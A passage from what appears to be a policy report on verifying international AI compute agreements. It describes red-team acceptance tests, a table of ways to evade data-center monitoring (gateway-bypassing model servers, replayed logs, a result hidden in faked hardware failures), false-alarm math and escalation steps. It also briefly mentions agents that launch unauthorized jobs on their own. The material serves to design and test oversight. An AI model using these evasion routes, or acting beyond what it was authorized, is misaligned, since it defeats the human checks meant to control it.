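Before relying on any of these designs, the parties should run an acceptance test in which a team of skilled attackers plants violations in a working data center during normal work and the verifier tries to find them. The team should know the design in detail because, as the system overview warns, a real operator could rehearse its attacks in secret on a copy of the system.

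| Planted violation | Evidence that should expose it |
|---|---|
| An optimizer experiment with a customer-support label | The code, and the text of the linked calls |
| A training job that staff start by hand | Power readings with no matching job |
| A model server that bypasses the gateway | Tapped traffic or chip-hours that the logged calls don't explain |
| 200 small experiments inside one reservation | Kernel logs, and repeated reads of the same data |
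| Log entries copied from a quiet night | Repeated sequence numbers, and disagreement with the power sensors |
| A researcher's password on a job that an agent designed | The agent's task entry and model calls |
| A four-bit result hidden in faked hardware failures | Possibly nothing |

A third party should draw up the list and give both sides a commitment to it before the test. Otherwise, an operator caught in a real violation could claim that it was part of the exercise.

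The results should include a separate count for each kind of violation, because an average would hide a kind that the verifier often misses. The test also needs a fairly large number of planted jobs of each kind. If the verifier finds all 10 planted jobs of one kind, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it finds all 60, the rate is probably above 95%.

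The test also has to measure false alarms during weeks when nobody plants anything. If 1% of 28,000 weekly jobs failed to match some other record, there would be 280 mismatches a week. At half a day each, 12 inspectors could clear only 120, and real violations would wait in a growing backlog. The parties would have to fix the causes, such as inaccurate clocks and out-of-date inventories, and run the test again.

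IFP has proposed a competition that would do much of this. Teams from national AI institutes, companies or elsewhere would each get a small cluster of under a megawatt, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements with one another. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP would base the mock agreements on what governments and AI companies think they may need, so at least one should restrict research by agents. If all of them limited large training runs instead, the winners might be good at detecting those runs but not research by agents.

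At 8.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a megawatt powers fewer than 1,000 chips, even without counting the power needed for cooling. That is enough for the optimizer test, but finding 64 busy chips among 1,000 is much easier than finding them among 100,000. IFP also wants industry and nonprofits to build a fully verifiable pilot data center, and intelligence agencies and others to try to evade its checks. The pilot would give better figures for false alarms and cost, especially if it ran ordinary commercial work. The price of hardware is an obstacle even in the early stages. IFP estimates that one rack-scale system costs over $3 million and that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions.

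The parties should also agree in advance on what happens when records don't match. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one place, a temporary pause of some computers, and partial penalties. For 64 chips that trained for five hours without a job, the timetable might look like this:

1. Within a day, the operator produces the missing entry and the code, or explains the fault.
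2. Within three days, the isolated computers rerun part of the declared work and compare it with the power readings.
3. If the answer still doesn't fit, the operator pauses the eight servers, and inspectors examine their disks and logs.
4. After two weeks without an explanation, the case goes to the governments, and the chip-hours count against the operator's limit.

The deadlines have to be short because the experiment's result may be in use by the end of the week. The monthly allowance for unexplained faults should also be small, or an operator could use it up on purpose.

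The procedure needs a separate route for agents that act on their own. An operator that reports an agent's unauthorized job before the verifier asks about it should get much more lenient treatment than one that waits. Otherwise, an honest operator that discovered such a job would have a reason to delete the evidence.
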